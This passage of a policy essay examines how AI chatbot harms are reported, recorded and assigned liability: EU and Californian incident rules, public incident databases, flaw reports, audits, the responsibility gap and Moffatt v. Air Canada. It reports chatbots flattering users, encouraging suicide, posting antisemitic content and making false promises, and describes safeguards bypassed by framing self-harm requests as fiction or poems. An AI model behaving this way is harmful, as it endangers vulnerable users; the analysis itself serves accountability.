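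In the second hypothetical event, a chatbot publishes antisemitic posts on a social network for 16 hours, as Grok did in July 2025. In Europe, the only category that might fit is a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, which must be reported within 15 days. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this category narrowly, as infringements that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale. Its examples include recruitment software that excludes candidates by ethnicity and credit scoring that excludes whole neighbourhoods. Posts that reach millions are large in scale, but it is harder to identify whose rights they interfered with, and which ones. A company could therefore reasonably argue that it need not report them. The guidance does not address the reporting duty for the largest models, which the Commission could interpret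 more broadly. The posts would not be reportable in California or New York.

In the third event, an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a customer a refund of a few hundred euros. No rule requires a report, because the chatbot is not high-risk, nobody is hurt, and the Commission's draft treats harm to property as serious only if the owner can no longer use the property as intended. The lack of a requirement seems right for one customer, who can go to a tribunal, as an Air Canada passenger did. It is less satisfactory if the same false answer goes to 50,000 customers, most of whom never complain.

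| Event | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest models | California and New York | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's suicide | Not reportable | Developer reports within 10 days if it suspects a causal link | Not reportable | Serious incident, if the chatbot contributed |
| Antisemitic posts | Not reportable | Arguable; within 15 days if so | Not reportable | Probably an incident, as harm to communities |
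| False refund promise | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Doubtful |

Under the European rules, the duty to report depends on details of the case. If the teenager had used a companion app that runs on a smaller model, nobody would have to report the death. If the app rented a top model from another company, that company would have the duty to report, but the app would have the conversation records. The code tries to address this split by having developers tell downstream companies and users about any direct channel for reporting. If the chatbot were a certified medical device, Article 73 would eventually apply, but only to breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting system.

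### What laws about catastrophe leave out

None of the chatbot failures from Tay to ChatGPT's sycophantic update would meet California's definition. Neither would the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, in which eight people were murdered. The statute counts only harm from a single incident, so 60 suicides in 60 different homes would not count as a catastrophe, even if the same fault in the same model had contributed to all of them. The 24-hour rule would not have covered the shooter's account in June 2025, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident.

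California's legislature wrote SB 53 for dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and models that escape human control, and a separate state law requires companion chatbot operators to report annually. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident lets a small office take every report seriously. But the harms that chatbots have been accused of causing tend to affect one person at a time, and officials will not learn of individual cases like these through either SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

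Europe's definition is much better because a single death is enough to qualify. The weakness is that, under the duty now in force, whether a company has to report depends on how capable its model is. A cheap companion app with a less capable model and a million lonely users may be more dangerous to a teenager than a highly capable model used mostly to write code.

### The case for compulsory reports

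The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of talks among 36 experts in December 2025, finds that AI incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and litigation. These channels are slow and show one case at a time. The reporters who found nearly 50 mental health crises among ChatGPT users, for example, had to assemble them case by case. The Commission's draft guidance puts early warning first among the aims of reporting. An authority that receives reports from every large developer could notice that several involve the same model version or the same kind of role-play.

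The other main argument for reporting is that developers can learn from each other's incidents, though the record is mixed. Microsoft publicly explained how Bing's chatbot had mirrored hostile users, but xAI still instructed Grok to do the same two years later. A regulator could do more than publish such an account, for example by asking every developer whether it had tested for the fault. But that requires staff who understand the reports and a legal power to act on them, and The Future Society warns in its summary that regulators rarely have both. It argues that reporting requirements without enforcement get incidents documented faster but do not prevent them.

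### Too many reports, and near misses

The usual objection to a broad reporting duty is that the authority would receive more reports than it could handle. As Sidhu and colleagues describe the disagreement, the EU requires reports of serious incidents only, while Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want mandatory reports of all incidents, regardless of severity, and of near misses. Supporters of broad reporting argue that some harms seem insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate, as with the airline's 50,000 customers.

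Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and people can learn from them without anyone dying. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. In a near miss involving a chatbot, the model might give a suicidal user instructions for suicide, but a relative happens to arrive in time to prevent the death.

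Reporting near misses to an authority is difficult because so many conversations might qualify. If OpenAI reported each of the roughly 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning, and an official spent ten minutes on every report, the authority would need about 5,000 full-time staff for OpenAI alone. Most of these conversations are not near misses, since the chatbot may have answered well or the person may have been in no immediate danger. But the company would have to decide which ones are, and it would be judging its own chatbot.

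The Future Society's summary proposes mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. This limits the number of reports, but mostly conscientious companies will report voluntarily. Under the EU's code, a near miss does not require its own report, but a company reporting a serious incident must include any related pattern of near misses, as individual cases or as totals. Near misses can also require a company to revise the model safety report it files with the AI Office. The code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report. For chatbots, totals are probably more useful. An authority would learn more from a quarterly count of conversations in which the model broke its own rules on suicide, checked against a random sample, than from a very large number of individual reports.

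### Unclear causes and the fear of confessing

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a company can nearly always point to another cause. If the law required proof of causation before a report, few incidents would be reported. The European rules therefore require only a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, and they allow an incomplete first report. The draft guidance on high-risk systems treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have occurred as it did without the malfunction. It also counts indirect causes, such as a wrong image analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. It excludes harm due to unexpected use but includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the Commission applied the same test to the largest models, chatbot companies would find it harder to use one of their favoured defences, that the user misused the product. Every developer can now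 foresee that a teenager might misuse a chatbot by presenting a question about suicide as fiction to get past the safeguards.

Finding the cause also requires evidence, and a quick repair can destroy it. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as examples of such changes. The rule need not delay a rollback by longer than it takes to send a message, but it would oblige the company to think about keeping the faulty version before replacing it. For the largest models, the code's chapter on incidents has no equivalent rule beyond a requirement to keep documentation for at least five years.

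Companies also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The assurance accompanies the form for the largest models, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). But plaintiffs' lawyers would still want to use a root-cause analysis stating that a safeguard failed. Lawmakers could go further and bar courts from using the report itself as proof of fault, while leaving the chat logs and test results open to plaintiffs. Families would then keep access to any evidence they could have obtained without the report. Lawmakers would also need large penalties for failing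 to report, because a company facing a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions may regard a $1 million fine as the cheaper risk.

### Who gets to read the reports

A full report on a suicide contains very private writing by the person who died, and it may also describe how to get around a safeguard that other users still rely on. The European code allows companies to redact reports where other EU law requires it, and neither the code's chapter on incidents nor Article 73 provides for publishing them. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and the legislature an annual summary without names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

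Keeping reports secret makes companies more willing to write candidly, but the public then has to trust the authority to act. None of the provisions described here requires the company to tell the victim's family that it has filed a report. With only a few incidents a year, an anonymised summary may have to be too vague for other developers to learn anything from it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the report confidential while the authority investigates, and then publish the cause and the remedy but not the conversation. Until something like that exists, outsiders will depend on voluntary databases, which draw largely on press reports.

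Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether any company has yet reported a chatbot incident under these rules. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a report under the AI Act or SB 53 about a chatbot's conversations with a user. Cal OES, California's emergency office, runs a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but its first annual summary is not due until 2027. In Europe, the AI Office could have received a report on a suicide without anyone outside knowing. Two of the best-known cases could not have led to such a report, because Adam Raine died in April 2025 and Grok's antisemitic posts appeared that July, before the duty on the largest models began to apply in August.

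## Public incident databases and outside scrutiny

Companies' reports to regulators are confidential, so anyone else who wants an overview of chatbot incidents has to rely on public databases. Researchers mostly use three: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Their staff and volunteers collect cases that are already public and have no power to question a company or see its records.

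### How cases get into the databases

Contributors to the AIID submit sources, mostly news articles, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs to an existing record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026, and that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The record therefore depends heavily on what a small group of volunteers happens to read.

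The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the test editors use to decide what to include. They look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that would probably not have happened in much the same way without that system. At least one source must support the essentials. Editors usually leave out a wrong answer that nobody relies on. They record allegations without judging whether they are true, and they continue to describe wrongdoing as alleged if a company settles a lawsuit without admitting anything.

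The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and then write the summaries. The page gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

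The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to count later ones as separate events. A language model compares new events with similar older ones and can merge them, but it misses some matches. When a death leads to a lawsuit months later, as Adam Raine's did, AIID editors would add the lawsuit to the record of the death, while the OECD's software might create a new entry.

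AIAAIC describes its repository as an independent, open, public-interest initiative. It accepts submissions from the public and also covers controversies and events that could have caused harm.

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some patterns are structurally ambiguous, which makes them hard for even careful editors to handle. For instance, a months-long relationship with a companion chatbot has no obvious date, and the same fault in a thousand conversations could count as one incident or a thousand.

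### What press coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a case must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must notice the harm, attribute it to AI, and keep a record of it. That record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of the six stages, only one in 64 would enter the database.

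Some incidents are much more likely to be lost than others. A chatbot's insult to a celebrity, made in English in front of millions of people, passes every stage within a day, while the case of a lonely man who gradually stops seeing his friends because he prefers a companion chatbot may never pass the first. Changes in coverage are also hard to interpret. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, but a share can fall just because journalists have become more interested in something else.

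### Why 77 matches do not mean ten times the harm

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories about the problem, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The same search of the AIID produced 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were general stories, including one about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

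The number of recorded incidents can rise because journalists pay more attention, because more people use chatbots, or because each conversation has become more dangerous. To separate these causes, the researchers estimated how many conversations there were and how many went badly. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they calculated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

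The estimates of answer quality relied on OpenAI's test results, which suggested that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
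| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Share of these conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

On these figures, the number of bad responses rose by two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half. A newspaper reader who saw only the first row would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous to talk to. More than a million additional bad conversations would go unmentioned if a company cited only the last row.

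The estimates are rough. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that every other chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, though companion chatbots may well be worse, and a bad response doesn't necessarily injure anyone. The researchers put the probability that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell at only 58.6%. They conclude that measuring harms this private requires surveys and company data instead of incident counts.

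### What companies reportedly do afterwards

The databases also contain information about responses to incidents. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries from all three databases and used the first article linked from each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the actions that each article reported. It found none in 2,803 articles, some of which did not describe an AI incident. The model then sorted the responses in 6,893 entries into 32 types, with up to five per entry.

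Depending on the database, 30% to 43% of the classified entries mentioned an investigation of the incident, and 34% to 45% mentioned action by courts, police or regulators. Between 20% and 25% mentioned restrictions on the system or its use. Only 3.3% to 4.4% mentioned denial or avoidance, which includes refusing to act and staying silent about a known harm.

That last figure is probably much too low. News outlets report explicit denials but rarely report a company's silence. The researchers also meant to count a company's defence in court as litigation, not denial, so OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would not qualify. And the first article about an incident may appear before the company has responded.

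Sorting the entries takes a lot of judgement. Two people who independently labelled 300 entries chose exactly the same labels for only 81 of them. The model agreed with each person more often than the two people agreed with each other, but all three had only the category names, not the definitions. The model mislabelled an entry about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing two of his sons. It recorded that someone had restricted the system, but the article was referring to Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

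More importantly, Popchanovska and colleagues recorded the responses that the press reported, but did not record whether those responses happened or worked. After Adam Raine's death, OpenAI said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers, and that statement counts the same as a finished safeguard. To learn which responses prevent a repeat, researchers would have to follow each incident for a year or two and check whether the same fault came back.

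### Who could have protected the children

Jiao and colleagues looked more closely at causes in their study of 1,331 incidents involving children. For each incident, they recorded the harm to the child, the wider harm to society, and the failure most directly involved. The incidents cover every kind of AI, and the child was often not the user. In 2023, for example, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no age check or filter on their own accounts could have protected them.

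Sexualised depictions were the most common harm to individual children, with 316 cases. The study's formal questions are about harms and failures, but the type of failure also suggests who could have intervened.

| Main failure | Incidents | Who could have intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable setting, weak oversight or misleadingly human-like design | 779 | The company behind the product, the institution using it, lawmakers |
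| Misuse | 297 | Platforms, through controls on their users |
| Faulty model | 196 | The developer |
| Mishandled personal data | 59 | Developer and deployer together |

In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A better model would have helped, and so would having a member of staff check the image before anyone sent the police.

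The researchers assigned each incident a single main failure, even if several contributed, so the model may have contributed to more than the 15% of incidents attributed to it. They classified the death of a fourteen-year-old Character.AI user as a case of misleading design, although the chatbot also failed to direct him to crisis help. Two coders agreed only moderately on the failures, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual minimum for firm conclusions. 1,143 of the cases came from the OECD's monitor, so they have the biases of its news sources.

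### Complaints from users

Users notice many problems that never reach a newspaper, and the company is the obvious place to report them. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. A few of those who had complained said they were met with deflection, blame or silence.

One user's companion on Nomi.AI kept introducing a sexual fetish into conversations meant to help with difficult emotions. The user contacted support, tried workarounds that others had posted online, and finally deleted the companion. According to this user, the lead developer told people who raised problems on the company's forums that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and critical posts disappeared. A Replika user received a "wall of legalese" and a suggestion that they had probably tried to get around the safeguards.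 Another user filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI over how its safety system handled emotional conversations, and had heard nothing after more than a month.

The researchers recruited participants from Reddit groups about AI companions and deliberately accepted their accounts without checking them or asking the companies. The interviews therefore show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. They also suggest why complaint figures would be unreliable. Many participants had been ridiculed for talking openly about their companions, and one had received death threats, which is a strong reason not to complain to anyone.

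Complaints make a company accountable when it has to answer them and users can appeal to someone else. With help from the digital rights group noyb, the Norwegian man was able to complain to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT's claim breached European rules on the accuracy of personal data. No equivalent body exists for most complaints about a chatbot's behaviour. Companies could at least give each complaint a number, a deadline and a named department, and publish how many they received and upheld.

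### Flaw reports from researchers

An outside researcher may find a fault before it hurts anyone. Suppose a chatbot refuses to describe methods of self-harm but does so when asked for a poem about them. Telling the company "your filter is broken" would help it little. A structured flaw report would give the date, the model version, the exact prompts and settings, the number of attempts, how many of them produced the fault, and the people at risk. The number of attempts matters because answers vary by chance, and a company could easily dismiss a fault that appears in 3 of 100 attempts after failing once to reproduce it.

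Outside researchers who find faults in chatbots can follow the practice in software security, where researchers commonly report a weakness to the company in private and allow a set period, often 90 days, for a fix before they publish. The procedure needs some changes for chatbots. The same prompt, such as a poem that triggers harmful behaviour, may work on several companies' models, so the report should go to all of them. Retraining may also reduce a fault without removing it, in which case the company should publish how often it still occurs.

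Researchers who test a chatbot's safeguards take a risk, because the company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around them. The company could ban their accounts or threaten to sue. It could remove much of this risk by promising not to act against people who test in good faith and protect users' data. Flaw reports also need a separate repository, because the AIID's editors classify a demonstrated weakness that has harmed nobody as an "issue" rather than an incident.

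### Staff who speak out

Neither users nor researchers can see how a company makes its decisions. Insiders have supplied much of what the public has heard about how OpenAI decided to launch the sycophantic update and not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, so it usually wouldn't protect an employee who reports that a chatbot flatters vulnerable users. California's general whistleblower law covers reports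 of illegal conduct, and a flattering chatbot may not be illegal.

The EU's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities fail to respond in time. This is a considerable advantage over SB 53, which doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, but the EU rules, too, cover only breaches of the law. A better rule for chatbots would protect any employee who reports in good faith to a regulator that a product is seriously injuring people, whether or not a specific law forbids it.

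Insiders can be wrong, and they may have seen only part of a decision or have a grievance against their employer. OpenAI disputes that Altman was involved in the Tumbler Ridge decision. Someone with access to the documents has to check insiders' accounts.

### Independent audits

Regularly scheduled audits do not depend on someone having the courage to speak out. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits. The requirement takes effect in 2028.

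An audit's value depends on the standard auditors hold the company to. If they check only whether a developer follows its own plan for preventing catastrophes, they learn little about how its chatbot treats a depressed teenager. To learn that, they would need to read many conversations. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with suicidal users and found no dangerous answer, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.1%. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply that ChatGPT has 1.2 million such users a week. Assuming one conversation per user, up to 1,200 conversations a week could still contain a dangerous answer.

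Auditors can check decisions and records more easily. They could compare the published system prompt with the one in use, or sample the accounts that reviewers decided not to refer to the police. Auditors are less likely to investigate thoroughly if the company chooses and pays them. A regulator could assign the auditor and bill the company.

### A body like those for air accidents

Audits examine a company's routine practices, whereas an investigation starts from one event. Aviation is the usual comparison for investigating AI incidents. American law requires the industry to report incidents, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* notes, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board is separate from the aviation regulator, so it can criticise the regulator's rules as well as the airline. It determines the probable cause and recommends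 changes, but cannot fine anyone. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, but the board writes the conclusions. Claimants may not use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for companies.

A similar body for AI could have examined the disputed decision at OpenAI in June 2025. Its staff could have read the messages between the reviewers and their superiors and published their findings without waiting for a trial. It could also have compared xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts with the company's internal records.

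The comparison with aviation has weaknesses. An aircraft crash is easy to recognise, but AI lacks the clear definitions that aviation has, according to the AI Incident Database. After a suicide, an investigator may be unable to determine what would have happened without the chatbot. There are also far too many possible cases to investigate them all, so the body would have to choose perhaps a few dozen a year, such as deaths preceded by troubling conversations and faults that reached very large numbers of users. It could still find out why a safeguard failed, even when it could not say whether the failure caused the death.

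### What an investigator would need

Any of these outsiders would need evidence that mostly sits on company servers.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The complete conversation, including answers the user replaced | What the chatbot wrote, and in response to what | The deployer; the user may have part of it |
| The exact model version and its settings | How often the fault recurs in repeated tests | The developer |
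| The system prompt, memory and retrieved documents | What instructions and information the model had | The deployer |
| Filter scores and thresholds | Whether a safeguard noticed the danger and why it did not act | Whoever runs the filter |
| Test results, reviewers' notes and messages about the decision | What staff knew and who decided | Each company, for its own part |

OpenAI holds nearly all of the relevant records for ChatGPT. If a small companion app rents its model from another company, an investigator has to obtain both companies' records and match them by time. Sidhu and colleagues write that deployers may be unable to monitor everything users put into a conversation. They also stress the value of organisational records, such as approvals and lists of the risks a company decided to accept.

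The conversation has to be complete because each side will quote the parts that suit it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the plaintiff quotes ChatGPT's admiring answers, and OpenAI counts the chatbot's refusals. Both accounts can be accurate, but only the full log would show whether the refusals came before or after the admiring answers, and how often the user got an answer by clicking the button again. The lawsuits now include disputes over who may see such logs.

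Keeping every conversation for ever would be a bad way for companies to make sure that the evidence always exists, because it would create an enormous store of people's confessions that could be stolen, or demanded by police or by the other side in a divorce. Removing names helps only a little, since people describe their jobs, families and illnesses, which can identify them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data.

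Users also have good reasons to delete chats, and European data protection law often gives them a right to have their data erased. The law exempts data needed for legal claims, but this helps only if somebody knows in time that there will be a claim. The family that took five months to discover their daughter's chats would have found nothing if she had deleted them and the company had erased deleted chats after 30 days.

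Lawmakers could avoid much of the conflict by treating the two kinds of evidence differently. Companies could keep system prompts, thresholds, test results and old model versions for years, because these contain little or no information about individual users, apart from whatever a model has memorised. They could delete conversations on the normal schedule unless something serious happened, such as a death, a ban for violence or a detailed complaint, in which case they would have to preserve that account's records. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to start preserving the records of Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025.

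Investigators would also need rules on publication. In aviation, American law bars the safety board from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish the relevant parts of a transcript. A chatbot investigator could likewise read a dead teenager's whole conversation and publish only the passages that explain the failure.

A freeze cannot recover chats that a user deleted long before anyone knew of the harm. Lawmakers could require companies to keep deleted chats for longer, but each extra month would mean storing millions of private conversations that nobody will ever need to investigate.

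## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

A complete chat log can show what the user typed, how the model responded and which safeguards failed, but people can still disagree about who should be held responsible for the result. The deployer can blame the developer's model, the developer can blame the deployer's settings, and both can blame the user. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns, it may not be fair to blame anyone for what it does.

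### The responsibility gap

The best-known version of this argument dates from 2004. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so the operator answers for it while it behaves that way, and the manufacturer answers for it when it does not.
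3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use. If it runs on a neural network, nobody can read those rules directly, and if it learns by trial and error, it has to make mistakes.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control everything it does, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what they could not control.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

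Matthias describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, but Matthias concedes in a footnote that it might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but in most chatbot cases the main question is whether a company is responsible for releasing an unpredictable system without proper warnings.

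The third premise only partly fits today's chatbots. Nobody can read a language model's rules from its weights, but the weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, so the developer can test the same model it releases. Matthias also worried about machines that act where their makers cannot see them, but a company can monitor a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

The large number of conversations also weakens the fourth premise. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations and holds ten million conversations a day. The company cannot know who will get a dangerous answer, but it can expect about ten a day, and the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. Matthias responds to this kind of argument that a statistic does not guarantee against errors, so it does not settle who is responsible. He is right that a known error rate does not prove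 fault, since car makers also know that some of their customers will die in crashes. But a company that knows the rate can decide whether to release the product and can be blamed for deciding badly.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen Tay

Tay fits Matthias's argument better than most chatbots, because strangers corrupted it within hours in a way that Microsoft had not predicted. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, nevertheless hold Microsoft responsible. They argue that software that learns from the public is always vulnerable in this way, so developers should expect it to behave in ways they did not anticipate. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" and consider it reckless to release such software without a clear sense of what it might become.

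A developer can take precautions that work against many different failures without having to foresee each one. Miller and colleagues recommend a controlled setting with volunteers, more testing and filtering, and openness about what the developer does not know. They think a university's ethics board would probably have objected to the Tay experiment. They also describe a less risky way to study human conversation. The social network Candid used learning software to classify users' posts and block offensive ones, but the software never wrote anything the public could read.

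They are less convincing on monitoring. They call human monitoring in the first 24 hours the minimum and claim it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. That would be true only if staff had approved each tweet before it appeared. Tay posted about 6,000 tweets an hour, so at ten seconds per tweet Microsoft would have needed about 17 people working at a time. Microsoft could have afforded that for a one-day experiment, but no company could do the same for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

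Miller and colleagues also assign some responsibility to the people who train a system, which for Tay included the users who fed it racist phrases. Those users acted on purpose, so they arguably deserve more blame for the content than Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft is still responsible because it had invited everyone on Twitter to take part and was the only party able to switch Tay off.

### Many hands and a few decisions

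Matthias worries that nobody has enough control. In a large company, the difficulty is often Bovens's problem of many hands, in which many people each have a little control. Before the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, some OpenAI staff added users' ratings to the training, others ran the tests, and others approved the launch. Each group could probably say truthfully that its work alone would not have caused the sycophancy.

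One way to assign responsibility is to identify who decided to release the chatbot, whose job it was to monitor it, and who decided to keep it running. These decisions and duties are far fewer than the contributions to the model, and a company can assign each of them to a named person in advance. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time. For example, OpenAI knew much more about ChatGPT's sycophancy when it restored the previous version than when it launched the April update.

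This reply does not close the gap completely, because a company may test carefully and respond quickly and its chatbot may still injure the first person who encounters an unknown fault. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that injury, but somebody has to bear the cost. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law can separate them by making a company pay compensation even if it did nothing wrong.

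### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund within days. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay.

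In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

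To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate and negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that the airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt would have paid $979.48 with the bereavement fare, so Rivers awarded the $650.88 Moffatt had paid above that amount, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

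Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but Rivers could decide the case without knowing who had built it or why it made the mistake. A customer with a small claim could hardly have investigated those questions. However, the decision has limited weight as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and the airline argued its case poorly. Air Canada did not explain why it should escape liability for a chatbot, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced.

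In May 2026 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, rejected a similar defence when it refused to treat a medical practice's chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The chatbot, on the practice's website, had falsely claimed that the practice's doctors held specialist titles, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026). CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

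### How English law might divide liability

Both cases concerned a business that used a chatbot to communicate with its own customers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos and supported by the Ministry of Justice, has considered the whole chain from developer to user. It published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended harm. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to consider it.

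Companies in the supply chain will mostly divide liability among themselves by contract. Where there is no contract, the injured person usually has to prove negligence: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm as a result. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce concludes that a careless user of AI and the developer of an application with a narrow purpose are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm to others. It considers the developer of a general-purpose model unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model could therefore face most of the claims. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass the cost on to the model's developer.

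The taskforce thinks a developer or deployer will rarely be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife maker, who knows that some customers will use knives in violent crimes. It leaves open an exception for a developer that creates a "source of danger" by releasing a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because the misuse of AI could have far more serious consequences. The comparison also fails because a knife maker never sees what customers do with the knife, whereas OpenAI's staff had read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations months before the shooting.

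The taskforce's reasoning about bad actors also does not fit a suicidal teenager who gets around a safeguard. Contributory negligence, which reduces damages when injured people are partly at fault, would suit such a case better than a complete defence. A court could decide that a distressed child was not at fault at all.

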